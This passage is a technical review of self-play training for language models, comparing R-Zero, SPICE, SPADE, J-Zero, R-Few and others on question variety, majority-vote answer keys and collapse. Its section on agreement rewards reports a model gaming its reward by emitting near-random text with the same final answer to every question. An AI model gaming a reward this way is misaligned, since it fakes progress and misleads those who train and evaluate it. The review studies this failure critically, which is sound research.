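R-Diverse's lead over R-Zero with Qwen3-4B-Base is only 0.7 points here, compared with 3.5 in its own paper. OCNR gains half a point with one model and loses slightly with the other, despite having twice as many candidate questions per round. Comparing each system's best round favors R-Zero, because it ignores the later decline that the other two systems were built to prevent. The researchers also had to rebuild both rivals from their published descriptions and may not have reproduced them exactly.

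R-Quest limits repetition by comparing each question with eight others chosen at random from the batch. A frozen copy of the base model decides whether the question is the same type of exercise as any of the eight, and a single match removes the difficulty reward. If a share *s* of the other questions are of the same type, the question passes with a probability of about (1 − *s*)⁸, which is 43% for a type that makes up 10% of the batch and 6% for one that makes up 30%. Under R-Zero, the five most common patterns grew from 17% to 69% of the solver's training questions over five rounds, compared with a fifth-round share of 24% under R-Quest.

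Stricter control made the tasks more varied, but the solver learned less. With 16 comparisons instead of eight, the share of the five largest patterns in the fourth round was 16.8% rather than 30.0%, but the solver's accuracy was lower in every round. Li, Huang and colleagues suggest that the stricter rule also suppressed harder versions of familiar exercises. A student who has solved one problem about chickens and rabbits may learn more from a version with three kinds of animal than from an easy question on a new topic. Prism scored lower with a heavier coverage bonus, and the 4B model scored lower with more of its vocabulary blocked, which also suggests that too much pressure for variety can hurt performance.

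Strange or invalid questions are an easy source of novelty. *R-Diverse* includes one among the late questions it prints to illustrate growing sophistication. The question calls a number *n* "super-divisible" if, for every divisor *d* of *n*, the remainder when φ(*n*) is divided by *d* is prime. Here φ(*n*) counts the whole numbers up to *n* that share no factor with it except 1. But 1 divides every *n*, and dividing by 1 leaves a remainder of 0, which is not prime, so no number is super-divisible and the question has no answer.

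R-Diverse's comparison of programs can't catch this kind of error. The method prompts the coding model to infer the most likely intended meaning of a flawed question and write a program for that meaning. In one example from the prompt, a question about speed includes an irrelevant voltage, and the sample program divides distance by time. A question with a missing condition can therefore produce an ordinary program and pass as a new exercise.

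Over ten rounds with Qwen3-4B-Base, the version of R-Quest that controlled repetition but did not check validity eventually collapsed. With only the validity check, accuracy fell less and stayed above that of the untrained model. The validity check had one advantage in this comparison, because the solver had learned to recognise invalid questions from about 1,900 examples labelled by GPT-5.6-Sol, while the repetition control had no such outside help.

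Vocabulary dropout also increased the share of ill-posed questions. Dineen and colleagues used GPT-4.1-mini to judge the questions that passed the gate in the fifth round. Blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the ill-posed share from 10% to 24% for the 4B model and from 9% to 21% for the 8B model. The well-posed questions were still more varied than those from the ordinary runs, so ill-posed questions do not account for all the added variety.

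The solver trained on the proposer's answers, so the number of questions with correct answers may help explain why the same mask helped one model and hurt the other. With the 8B model, blocking 25% of the vocabulary raised the number of admitted questions with correct answers from 163 to 325. With the 4B model and the same mask, the gate admitted 276 more questions than in the ordinary run, but the number with correct answers fell from 275 to 269.

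## Why self-play without outside information breaks down

Varied questions do little good if their answer keys are wrong. In ungrounded self-play, the keys usually come from a vote among the solver's own answers, so the solver's most frequent answer becomes the key even when it is wrong.

### How a vote can reinforce an error

Suppose a solver gives the same wrong answer to a question 50% of the time, the right answer 30% of the time, and a different one on each remaining attempt. In ten attempts, the wrong answer gets more votes than the right one about 71% of the time. The right answer wins about 18% of the time, and the rest are ties. More attempts make the problem worse. With 100, the wrong answer wins about 99% of the time.

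If the wrong answer becomes the key, attempts that give it receive the full reward and correct attempts receive nothing. Suppose each training update multiplies the odds of the rewarded answer by 1.5. After three updates, the wrong answer has grown from 50% of attempts to 77%, and the right answer has shrunk from 30% to 14%. Ten attempts will usually contain eight or more matches with the key, so R-Zero's gate rejects the question as too easy. The solver appears to have mastered the question, and nothing in the loop can reveal the mistake.

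Chen and colleagues show how such an error might begin. In one attempt at an expression discussed earlier, 384 ÷ (52 × 2) + 7³ − 111, the solver found that 384 ÷ 104 is about 3.69, kept only the 3, and answered 235. If most attempts drop the fraction, 235 wins the vote and becomes the answer key, and the solver may learn to drop fractions in other divisions too. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a model cannot correct a consistent mistake without outside guidance.

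Voting can still raise overall accuracy. Suppose the solver gets the right answer 60% of the time on 60 out of 100 questions, and behaves as in the example above on the other 40. Its overall accuracy is 48%. If training continues until the solver always gives its most common answer, accuracy rises to 60%, because it now always gets the 60 easier questions right. The overall figure doesn't show that it now always gets the other 40 wrong.

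With 40 easier questions and 60 harder ones, the same training lowers accuracy from 42% to 40%. A proposer that looks for harder tasks can therefore make training on the majority vote harmful. In R-Zero, the proposer earns a reward of 1 for a question on which five of ten answers agree and 0.8 for one on which six agree, so it gets slightly more for the kind of question on which the vote is usually wrong. Wu, Tan and colleagues observe in *Beyond Majority Voting* that correct solutions to complex reasoning problems are often in the minority, and the vote fails in those cases.

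### R-Zero beyond the third round

Huang and colleagues report three rounds of R-Zero, and the average mathematics score rose in every round for all four models they tried.

| Model | Before training | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 42.58 | 48.06 | 48.44 | 49.07 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.18 | 53.39 | 53.84 | 54.69 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 26.64 | 27.76 | 28.20 | 29.32 |
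| OctoThinker-8B | 36.41 | 37.80 | 38.23 | 38.52 |

The two Qwen models made most of their progress in the first round. Meanwhile, the share of correct answer keys fell from 79% to 63%, according to VentureBeat's *Forget data labeling*. Scores can keep rising while the keys get worse, as long as the correct keys help more than the wrong ones hurt. Huang told VentureBeat that this decline was a fundamental problem for this kind of training.

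According to Liu and colleagues, Huang and colleagues also observed an early peak followed by a decline. Other groups have since seen the same pattern, though they disagree about when the decline starts. In the runs reported in *R-Diverse*, Qwen3-4B-Base peaked in the third round and was almost back to its starting score by the fifth.

In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) describe the longest run, in which they trained Qwen3-4B-Base with R-Zero for 15 rounds. At five points, they sampled eight solutions to each of 500 held-out mathematics problems. Accuracy on a single attempt peaked at 42.99% in the fourth round and fell to 28.93% by the fifteenth. These accuracies are much lower than the MATH scores in other papers, at least partly because an answer counted as correct only if it matched the reference exactly. Wang and colleagues date the decline to the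 ninth round, but in their own results accuracy had already fallen to 38.28% in the eighth.

The share of problems the solver got right at least once in eight attempts also fell, from 75.4% to 55.6%. If the solver had only become more consistent, it would have lost some rarer correct answers but kept its single-attempt accuracy. Both measures fell, so this was a collapse. The average number of different correct solutions per problem also dropped, from 2.64 to 1.41.

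The run can't show how much of the collapse came from wrong answer keys, because the proposer was also training and a narrowing range of questions could have contributed. Separating the two causes requires a run with a fixed set of questions.

### Agreement as the only reward

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on questions written by people, without the answers. The model made 32 attempts at each question and earned a reward for every attempt that matched the most common answer. The researchers compared this with ordinary reinforcement learning, which used the correct answers.

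They trained separate models on problems from MATH, on older problems from the AIME competition, and on DAPO, a collection of 17,398 mostly competition problems. They tested all of them on AMC and on the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME. With the MATH and AIME training sets, voting did about as well at its peak as training on correct answers. With all three training sets, it roughly doubled the untrained model's average score. Memorization may explain part of that gain, since this is the model that could recite many AMC problems and some from AIME 2024.

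On DAPO, accuracy peaked after about 400 to 600 training steps and then fell sharply, while the model trained on correct answers kept improving. Training for more than two passes through MATH led to a similar collapse. As accuracy fell, the model's reward jumped. Its outputs were now essentially random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every question.

This behaviour earns the maximum reward, because a model that answers 7 to every question always agrees with itself. Correct answers would earn no more and are much harder to find. Shafayat and colleagues therefore expect long training on agreement to end this way whenever the constant answer is easier to learn than the mathematics.

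R-Zero is partly protected from this failure because it sets the answer key for each question before the solver's training in that round begins, whereas Shafayat and colleagues take a new vote at every step. An R-Zero solver that started answering 7 to everything would match the key only on the few questions where it was already 7. If the solver did so anyway, its answers to each of the next round's questions would all agree, and the gate would admit none of those questions. R-Zero's keys can still become less accurate from one round to the next, so a gradual collapse is still possible.

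Agreement is one of several signals that a model can produce about its own answers. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training* groups it with rewards for confidence. One such reward favours low entropy, where the model puts most of its probability on a few possible next words, and another favours probabilities far from an even spread. Researchers reported promising early gains with these rewards too, followed by concerns that models were exploiting them. In the example at the start of this section, the easiest way for the solver to become more confident is to give its most common wrong answer more often. A confidence reward would therefore reinforce that answer, as the vote does.

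### Self-made labels that improved

A vote requires answers that a program can compare, so it doesn't work for essays or advice. *J-Zero* (Chu, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) adds a third model, the judge, which scores the solver's responses. The solver learns to raise its score, and the proposer learns to write tasks that lower it.

The judge trains on pairs of responses labelled better and worse. Chu and colleagues set the labels by how each response was produced, rather than letting the judge choose them. In one kind of pair, the solver's response is labelled better than the proposer's response to the same task, because only the solver has practised answering. In the other kind, the proposer splits the task into smaller ones, the solver answers each, and the proposer combines the results. The combined response is labelled better than the solver's single attempt at the whole task.

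To check these labels in the Qwen3-4B-Base runs, Chu and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 to choose the better response in each pair, showing the responses in both orders and ignoring ties. In the first round, Claude's choices matched 87.9% of the labels that favoured the solver over the proposer, but only 21.1% of those that favoured the combined response. Agreement with the solver-over-proposer labels then fell to about 66%. Agreement with the labels favouring the combined response passed 50% in the fourth round and later reached 70% to 80%.

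Each task in the judge's training set supplies one pair of each kind. Across both kinds, excluding ties, the labels agreed with Claude about 55% of the time in the first round and roughly 70% later. Claude is also a language model, though, and its preferences may differ from people's. In J-Zero, a solver that gets better at small tasks produces better combined responses, which improves the labels. In R-Zero, by contrast, the vote became less reliable as training went on.

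With Qwen3-4B-Base, J-Zero improved in all ten rounds, while R-Zero peaked in the second. J-Zero's average rose by 9.47 points on benchmarks with checkable answers or instructions and by 11.23 on open-ended writing and advice. But its solver trained for only 150 steps over those ten rounds, far fewer than the 400 to 600 after which Shafayat and colleagues' model began to collapse.

Despite the "Zero" in its name, J-Zero uses outside information. Its judge starts as Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an existing model trained to score responses, and brings in preferences that the solver's own weights don't contain. A version with a frozen judge kept pace for three rounds and then levelled off, finishing 1.66 points lower on the checkable benchmarks and 4.44 points lower on the open-ended ones. Updating the judge on pairs made inside the loop therefore seems to have added something useful to its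 original training.

### The data processing inequality

Information theory gives a general reason to expect closed loops to fail. Processing data can't add information about where the data came from, a theorem known as the data processing inequality. If a photograph of a number plate is too blurred to distinguish a 3 from an 8, software working from that photograph alone can sharpen the image, but the digit it shows will be a guess.

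Li, Sun and Deng (2026), in *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis*, apply this theorem to models that train on their own output. They write *X* for whatever determines which answers are correct and *Z*ₜ for the model's weights at the start of round *t*. The mutual information *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) measures, in bits, how much knowing the weights reduces uncertainty about *X*. The argument makes two assumptions:

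- The loop produces the round's tasks, attempts and keys from the current weights, with random numbers that have nothing to do with *X*.
- Training produces the next weights from this material, again with no other source of information about *X*.

It follows that *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ₊₁) ≤ *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ). If *D* is the material produced in the round and *Z* is the new weights, together they contain *I*(*X*; *D*) + *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) bits about *X*, where the second term is what *Z* adds once *D* is known. The same total equals *I*(*X*; *Z*) + *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*). By assumption, *I*(*X*; *Z* | *D*) is zero, and *I*(*X*; *D* | *Z*) can't be negative, so *I*(*X*; *Z*) can't be larger than *I*(*X*; *D*). The same reasoning shows that *D* can't contain more information about *X* than the old weights did.

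Random sampling doesn't raise the limit, because although it gives the model more answers to choose from, something still has to pick out the right ones. If an outside signal *S* helps to choose, the limit becomes *I*(*X*; *Z*ₜ) + *I*(*X*; *S* | *Z*ₜ), where the last term measures the information about *X* that *S* provides beyond what is in the weights. An interpreter, a proof checker or a fixed judge can provide such a signal.

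The theorem rules out an increase in information. Li and colleagues go further, saying that each round normally loses information because samples are finite and training is imperfect, and that performance therefore declines. This stronger claim doesn't follow from the inequality. Self-play usually adjusts the existing weights instead of building new ones from the round's data alone, so knowledge that no task uses can survive. A fall in mutual information also isn't the same as a fall in benchmark accuracy.

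Li and colleagues give an example of decline from their own unfinished work. They asked a judge model to infer from a conversation what the user wanted, then decide whether each response complied. In every round, they trained the judge on its own earlier verdicts. It accepted fewer and fewer responses and eventually rejected nearly all of them, although the responses hadn't changed. They don't report the model's size or its acceptance rates.

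They regard a judge that changes along with the solver as closing the loop again, and they recommend keeping the judge fixed. J-Zero's updated judge did better than its frozen one, but it was trained on pairs whose labels did not depend on its scores, whereas the judge that drifted was trained on its own verdicts. J-Zero's ten rounds with one small model show that a changing judge need not deteriorate straight away, but they can't show that its judge would remain reliable indefinitely.

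### What computation can add

The inequality is hard to reconcile with some self-play results. Chen and colleagues' model became much better at three-digit multiplication, although they never gave it any correct products. If the loop added no information about multiplication, where did the extra correct answers come from?

Mutual information doesn't measure how much computation it takes to use the information in a model's weights. The rules of multiplication determine the product of 48,317 and 90,264, so the product adds no information for an ideal calculator that knows the rules. A small language model may contain the same rules and still get the product wrong. Training can make it apply the rules more reliably without adding any information that they don't already determine.

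Some tasks are also much easier to create than to solve. A proposer can multiply 89 by 97 and ask the solver for the factors of 8,633. The proposer knows the answer because it started with the factors, while the solver has to search for them. By practicing on such tasks, a model that knows how to multiply can learn to factor. Absolute Zero's find-an-input tasks use this difference, but R-Zero doesn't, because its proposer supplies only the question and the solver's vote determines the answer key.

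Liu and colleagues base their reply to the data processing argument on this point. They accept that a model can't create new information in the ordinary sense from its own weights. But how much a model can *learn* from a dataset depends on the model's size and available compute. They measure this with *epiplexity*, the amount of learnable structure, introduced in earlier sections.

The epiplexity of data *X* is |*P*|, the description length of the predictive model *P* that minimises |*P*| + E[log 1/*P*(*X*)] among all models within given size and computing limits. The second term is the average number of bits needed to encode the data using the model's predictions. Copies of one question and random digits both score low, while worked multiplications score higher because a model has to learn a method to predict them.

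Nobody can search through every possible model, so Liu and colleagues estimate epiplexity from a training run. They record the model's prediction error on each piece of text when it first appears in training, then subtract the trained model's error on the same text. The sum of these differences is roughly how much there was to learn from the text.

In one experiment, three models wrote tasks of Absolute Zero's three types, and Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters trained on them. Stronger proposers wrote tasks with more learnable structure, and program-writing tasks had far more of it than the other two types. The estimated amount of learnable structure rose with the size of the model being trained, then fell. Liu and colleagues suggest that the largest models memorised the data instead of learning its patterns.

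In the other experiment, a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model went through nine rounds of self-play. The table gives the estimated epiplexity of its tasks in thousands of bits.

| Round | Write the program | Find an input | Predict the output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 75.7 | 48.8 | 146.2 |
| 2 | 76.7 | 49.4 | 156.3 |
| 3 | 458.9 | 49.2 | 148.9 |
| 4 | 459.6 | 162.5 | 157.4 |
| 5 | 76.5 | 50.2 | 45.4 |
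| 6 | 76.7 | 177.6 | 45.2 |
| 7 | 462.1 | 181.3 | 151.7 |
| 8 | 77.2 | 183.3 | 151.8 |
| 9 | 474.3 | 49.2 | 160.0 |

On find-an-input tasks, the solver's average reward rose from 0.147 to 0.941 over the nine rounds, yet the tasks had almost the same estimated structure at the end as at the beginning. Liu and colleagues interpret the large swings as a sign that self-play without further controls doesn't evolve steadily.

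The swings may be an artifact of the estimation method. In each column, the values cluster around a low level and a high one, with nothing in between. Training runs for several passes through the data, and the estimate comes from whichever pass gives the shortest total description. If a small change in the data changes which pass is best, the estimate could jump even though the tasks are much the same. The experiment can't rule this out, and Liu and colleagues say that the measure "isn't yet widely validated".

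The multiplication result already shows that a model can gain skill without gaining facts, so the reply to the data processing argument doesn't depend on these numbers. Epiplexity would be more useful if it could predict when those gains will stop, but the nine rounds don't yet support that use.

### Levelling off or collapsing

A closed loop can't learn what year a village railway station opened if the year isn't in the model's weights. The solver might settle on the right year by luck, but the loop has no way to distinguish it from a wrong one. The loop can improve skills such as multiplication as long as the model's most common answers are mostly right and practice makes its methods more reliable. Liu and colleagues agree with Li and colleagues that this improvement has a limit, so they want self-play systems to seek outside information.

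Performance can plateau at the limit without getting worse. If the solver answers consistently, attempts at the same question earn the same reward, so training changes little. A plateau also results if a gate runs out of questions to admit. Collapse requires a training signal that stays strong after it has stopped favoring correct answers, as happened on DAPO, where the reward rose while accuracy fell.

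Some published runs are too short to tell a plateau from the start of a collapse, and researchers often choose which moment to report. Chen and colleagues report the best test accuracy reached within 100 steps. Chu and colleagues stop each method when its benchmark average starts to drop, so the plateau they describe for the frozen judge might have become a decline with more training. Shafayat and colleagues suggest using a small set of problems with known answers to decide when to stop. This is sensible, but it brings in outside information, even though none of it enters the training data.

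Wang and colleagues tried to decide when to stop training without such problems. After each round, they trained a small language model, Pythia-160M, on that round's questions and answers, then measured how much worse it predicted the next round's text than the text it had trained on. When this difference stayed below a tenth of its first value for two rounds in a row, they assumed the loop had stopped producing anything new. In six 15-round runs with Qwen3-4B-Base, the difference first fell below that level one to four rounds before accuracy peaked. In the R-Zero run, it did so just one round before the peak, so the rule, which requires two low rounds, could not have stopped training before the peak. Stopping by this rule raised average accuracy from 39.01% to 46.32%, less than a percentage point below what the best possible stopping times would have given.

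The rule doesn't distinguish new knowledge from nonsense, because the small model would also predict random text poorly. A solver that started producing gibberish, as the one trained on DAPO did, might even appear to be learning again.

In all six runs, accuracy on mathematics problems rose, levelled off and then declined. Wang and colleagues list Absolute Zero among the methods they tested. It gets its answer keys from a Python interpreter, so they don't depend on a vote that could be wrong. But the interpreter can only check what programs do, and the runs measured mathematics. An outside source of correct keys evidently doesn't guarantee lasting improvement at a different skill.

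## What documents and real problems add to self-play

A Python interpreter can check what a program returns, but not whether an answer about eclipses or contract law is correct. Documents cover such subjects, and a passage used to come up with a question may also contain its answer. SPICE tests how much a model gains from documents, and Liu and colleagues compared it with R-Zero and Absolute Zero on four starting models.

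### How SPICE turns a passage into a task

SPICE uses 20,000 web documents. Half come from Nemotron-CC-Math, a collection of mathematical pages, and half from NaturalReasoning, which covers general subjects. One model plays both roles.

1. The system picks a passage at random, up to 5,992 tokens long.
2. The proposer reads the passage and chooses a format: either a question with four options or a free-form question with a short answer, such as a whole number, an expression or a phrase of at most three words.
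3. The proposer writes a question and an answer key. It gets up to 1,024 attempts per passage to produce a question in the right format.
4. The solver makes eight attempts without seeing the passage, and a program compares each one with the key.
5. The proposer earns the variance reward described earlier, the solver earns 1 for each match, and both rewards adjust the same weights.

The standard run repeats this for 640 iterations with a batch size of 128.

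The answer key doesn't come from a vote among the solver's own answers, so the solver can't reinforce its most common error as long as the proposer's key is right.

The solver learns new facts only indirectly, because it never reads the passage and its only feedback is whether each attempt matched the answer. If it has no information about when a village station opened, its eight free-form attempts will probably all be wrong, and it will learn nothing. With four options, a lucky guess can teach it the year, but identifying one option in four provides at most two bits of information. The prompt sensibly instructs the proposer to write questions that combine several ideas instead of testing a single fact.

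Facts could also reach the solver through the shared weights. The proposer quotes the passage in its output, and reinforcing high-reward outputs could make the model memorize some of the quoted text. Liu and colleagues don't test for this.

### What changed when the documents were there

The table gives average scores on 11 mathematics and general-reasoning benchmarks. The fixed proposer is Qwen3-32B-Instruct, a larger model that also wrote its questions from documents but was not updated during training.

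| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | Absolute Zero | Fixed 32B proposer | SPICE |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.8 | 39.5 | 40.7 | 43.0 | 44.9 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 43.0 | 46.3 | 46.5 | 45.6 | 48.7 |
| OctoThinker-3B | 14.7 | 20.3 | 21.7 | 21.0 | 25.2 |
| OctoThinker-8B | 20.5 | 29.9 | 29.4 | 28.2 | 32.4 |

SPICE has the highest average in every row. With Qwen3-4B-Base, the fixed proposer gained 7.2 points to SPICE's 9.1, so most of the improvement didn't require training a proposer. But with the other three models it did worse than Absolute Zero, and with two of them it also did worse than R-Zero. So a capable proposer with a good supply of documents doesn't reliably beat self-play without documents.

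R-Zero and Absolute Zero differ from SPICE in many ways, so a better test of what documents add is to remove them from SPICE itself. Liu and colleagues did this with Qwen3-4B-Base, which reached 43.9 when trained with documents and 40.7 without them. The lower score is still 4.9 points above the untrained model's, although they argue in the paper's introduction that models without external grounding "inevitably plateau or collapse".

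Removing the passages takes away both the content of the tasks and the source of the answer keys, so the 3.2-point difference could come from wider subject matter, better keys or both. The run with documents finished a point below the 44.9 in the main table, though the setup appears to be the same, which suggests that differences of about a point mean little here.

The main table also calls for some caution because 20 of SPICE's 44 individual benchmark scores match, to the decimal, another method's score or the untrained model's for the same starting model. Ties are unsurprising on a small benchmark such as AMC, but they are harder to explain on MMLU-Pro, which has thousands of questions. R-Zero and SPICE both score 37.4 there with OctoThinker-8B. There may be an innocent explanation, but the paper doesn't discuss the ties.

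Liu and colleagues also checked whether both roles improved during training. When they gave the solver from step 200 questions written by progressively later proposers, its pass rate fell from 55% to 35%. When they gave progressively later solvers questions from the step-200 proposer, the pass rate rose from 55% to 85%. The rise is weak evidence that most of the early answer keys were correct, since solvers came to agree with them without seeing the passage. The fall could be due to questions that required harder reasoning, but it could also be due to more wrong answer keys or more questions that make no sense without the passage.

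### Mathematical and general documents

The choice of documents strongly affects what the model gets better at. The averages below come from the individual benchmark scores that Liu and colleagues report for Qwen3-4B-Base.

| Documents | Mathematics (7 benchmarks) | General reasoning (4 benchmarks) | All 11 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None (before training) | 40.3 | 27.9 | 35.8 |
| General only | 44.4 | 37.0 | 41.7 |
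| Mathematical only | 53.6 | 29.8 | 45.0 |
| Both | 50.6 | 35.0 | 44.9 |

In SPICE, mathematical documents raised the mathematics average by about 13 points and the general average by only 2. General documents raised the general average by about 9 points and the mathematics average by 4. Choosing the corpus therefore partly sets the training goal, even though SPICE's reward doesn't refer to one.

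Liu and colleagues conclude that the combination works best overall, because their summary table gives the mathematical documents an average of 43.2. However, the 11 scores for the mathematical documents in their appendix average 45.0, level with the combination. The combination is a compromise between two specialised corpora, and its overall rank depends on how many benchmarks of each kind are included in the average.

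The comparison of question formats has the same problem. Training only on free-form questions averages 45.1 across the 11 detailed scores, not the 43.7 in the summary, and again roughly equals the combined version. Training only on multiple-choice questions averages 43.0 but has the best general-reasoning average, 36.0 compared with 31.8 for free-form questions. At least three of the four general benchmarks are largely multiple-choice. Since the proposer picks a format to suit each passage, general documents may lead to more multiple-choice practice, and part of their apparent effect on general reasoning could then come from the format.

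### Passages that seed whole programs

SPADE, released in August 2026 by a group that overlaps with SPICE's, uses documents more loosely. The proposer writes a game based on a passage, and the game's code scores the solver, so the passage supplies content but no answer key. Liu and colleagues used 10,000 mathematics documents and 5,000 science documents for the games.

The link between passage and task can be slight. At the start of training, a forum post about a car loan shared with an elderly grandfather became a game about a family dispute over the car, with a will that may or may not exist. Late in training, a textbook exercise about a heated gas became a simulated laboratory where the solver has to run the heating and expansion and take measurements. In a separate version of SPADE for tool use, the passages are pieces of computer code, and the proposer is told not to take a task's subject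 from them. One snippet of database code led to a banking task. In this version, the passages mainly add variation, much as random words might.

SPADE also keeps a memory of up to 200 earlier games and records how much a hint helped the solver in each. The proposer receives some of the games where the hint helped most and writes variations on them. Liu and colleagues tested the documents and the memory separately in the games setting with Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507. The full run lasted 400 steps. "Variety" is the Vendi score divided by the number of games, so 0.68 corresponds to 68 effectively different games in every 100.

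| Run | Average on 8 benchmarks | Variety |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before training | 50.2 | |
| Full SPADE | 58.3 | 0.68 |
| Without memory | 53.2 | 0.69 |
| Without documents | 53.5 | 0.04 |
| Documents, but no proposer training or memory | 40.5 | 0.70 |

The run without documents lost almost all variety in its games. Between steps 290 and 312, it produced 41 games in a row about moving through a rotating maze. Over the same steps, the full system produced games about radar, volcanoes and blood disorders, among other topics.

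Although variety collapsed in this run, its benchmark average still beat the untrained model's by 3.3 points. That figure comes from the run's best checkpoint, at step 111, close to when its games were most varied. Later in training, its scores could fall below the untrained model's. Choosing each run's best checkpoint on the same benchmarks used to report results inflates every run's score, and it hides most of the drop in runs that get worse.

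The memory may have contributed to the mazes. The run without documents kept its memory, so the proposer was repeatedly asked for variations on its own earlier games, with no new material to draw on. The comparison lacks a run with a trained proposer and neither documents nor memory, which would have separated the two effects. But memory can't be the whole explanation, because this run had only about 1.6 effectively different games out of every 24 at the very start, when there was little in the memory to copy.

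The last row of the table is the best evidence that documents aren't enough. That run had the most varied games, yet the model scored 9.7 points lower after training than before. The run lacked both proposer training and memory, so it's unclear which omission caused the drop. A fixed set of games that GPT-5.5 wrote from documents did better, averaging 53.0, but that was still well below the full system. A fixed set of this kind, apparently the same one, scored only 0.12 for variety, so giving a strong model documents doesn't ensure variety either.

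### Specifying the kind of task

For tool use, much of the outside guidance comes from written specifications. SPADE's prompt assigns each task one of ten everyday domains and a pattern. One pattern requires the solver to look something up before it changes anything. Another leaves a necessary value out of the request, such as the order number in "cancel my most recent order", so the solver must find it with a tool.

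That second pattern is almost the opposite of what Tool-R0 rewards, a request that states the call's values verbatim. Neither specification requires the solver to guess, but SPADE's leaves it more to do.

Liu and colleagues report that tool-use training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's score on ACEBench-Agent, a test of multi-step tool use, from 62.0 to 75.9. Scores on two other benchmarks rose less, from 49.0 to 54.7 and from 49.0 to 52.6. They observe that the gains were largest where the benchmark's tasks most resembled the generated ones. This is partly by design, since people wrote the goal into the specification and the prompt describes the same kind of tasks as the benchmarks, though the proposer saw none of the actual benchmark tasks.

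A specification doesn't guarantee that the answer key matches the request. In one banking task printed by Liu and colleagues, the user asks to pay an invoice from a checking account, but the program tests only whether the invoice has been paid. A solver that pays from savings would pass that check. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their checks miss such details.

### A few human examples in the prompt

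A document supplies a subject but doesn't show what a good question looks like. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* adds examples of good questions to R-Zero's loop. Its system, R-Few, puts zero to five human-labelled questions in the proposer's prompt each time. With no examples, the proposer works as it does in R-Zero.

R-Few draws its examples from 1% or 5% of WebInstruct, a collection of 232,000 questions. That is roughly 2,300 or 11,600 questions, so the pool is fairly large even though each prompt contains few examples.

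The solver also trains on the human questions, which get extra weight and use their own answers as answer keys. The proposer's new questions still get their keys from a vote. The human examples therefore ground R-Few in three ways, by influencing the content of new tasks, supplying some trustworthy keys, and showing what sort of question the training is for.

The solver trained for 100 steps and the proposer for 50. The averages cover nine benchmarks.

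| Starting model | Before training | R-Zero | R-Few, 1% | R-Few, 5% | General-Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 41.9 | 48.2 | 49.9 | 50.7 | 54.3 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 49.9 | 53.7 | 55.1 | 56.7 | 56.0 |

General-Reasoner was trained on the full WebInstruct collection. R-Few used a twentieth as many human questions and matched General-Reasoner with the 8B model, but it was still clearly worse with the 4B model.

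SPICE provides a check on these margins because it reports separate runs of R-Zero on the same nine benchmarks, averaging 46.6 for the 4B model and 53.7 for the 8B model. The two sets of results agree on the 8B model but differ by 1.6 points on the 4B model, almost as much as R-Few gained there from 1% of the human data. R-Few's 3-point gain on the 8B model with 5% of the data is more convincing.

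These gains don't show that the examples helped by steering the proposer. The additional solver training on human questions with reliable answers might account for much of the improvement. The paper reports tests of three changes with the 8B model: leaving the proposer untrained, skipping a short warm-up that taught it the required format, and removing the selection of medium-difficulty questions. Leaving the proposer untrained did the most harm, lowering the mathematics average from 71.0 to 68.0 and the general average from 38.9 to 37.4. None of the tests removes the examples from the prompt while keeping them in the solver's training.

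The text describes a term in the proposer's reward that favors similarity to the human questions, to keep the proposer close to them, but this term is missing from the printed formula and algorithm. If the formula and algorithm are accurate, the human questions influence the proposer only through its prompt.

The clearest evidence of steering is in the proposers' questions. *Guided Self-Evolving LLMs with Minimal Human Supervision* tracked the share of different two-word sequences in them. For R-Zero, this measure fell from 35 to below 20 in the first 50 steps. It then rose again, but the questions also became much longer, and longer texts naturally contain more different word pairs. The later rise is therefore weak evidence that the tasks became more varied. For R-Few, both question length and this measure stayed stable.

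Questions from both R-Zero and R-Few grew harder. The researchers measured this by how often Qwen3-8B-Base got the questions wrong, using new answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro as the reference. They attribute R-Zero's increase mainly to longer questions and R-Few's to harder reasoning. This is plausible for R-Few because its questions stayed about the same length, but the researchers did not compare questions of equal length from the two systems. Human examples in a prompt would probably keep questions at a human length whether or not they improve the reasoning.

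The choice of examples can also direct what the solver learns. When the human questions came from one subject at a time, the largest gains on MMLU-Pro tended to be in that subject. Mathematics examples helped most broadly. Mathematics was strongly linked with physics, and business with economics. This fits the pattern in SPICE's corpora.

### Hard problems as goals

Examples of good questions still don't identify the skills the solver lacks. *GASP* (2026) starts from "goalposts", real coding problems that ordinary reinforcement learning failed to solve. For each goalpost, the proposer writes an easier version, the "lemma", and then a harder version of the lemma, the "lift". The aim is to close the gap to the goalpost during training.

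Suppose the goalpost is to find the cheapest route through a network when a traveller may use three roads for free and must visit certain towns. The lemma might be to find the cheapest route without those rules. A useful lift would add one free road. But a lift could instead just make the network enormous, which would make the problem harder without bringing it closer to the goalpost. The two-step procedure keeps the problems on the goalpost's subject, but it doesn't ensure that the added difficulty is relevant.

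The results suggest that some lifts did lead toward the goalposts. *GASP* reports that the trained model solved goalposts that none of the comparison methods could solve. On LiveCodeBench, a benchmark of programming problems, it improved pass@20, the share of problems solved in at least one of 20 attempts, by 2.5% over self-play without goalposts. This modest gain is better evidence of general skill than the solved goalposts are, because the goalposts shaped the training tasks.

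GASP shows its proposer the hard problem, and Self-Guided Self-Play similarly shows its proposer the target theorem. SOAR's proposer never sees the hard problem; SOAR measures progress instead. Showing the proposer a problem takes less compute than measuring progress, but it gives no evidence about whether a particular task helped.

### What a passage can secure

Liu and colleagues write that SPICE's documents ensure "factual accuracy throughout the self-play loop". This claim is too strong, because errors can occur at several steps between the document and the answer key.

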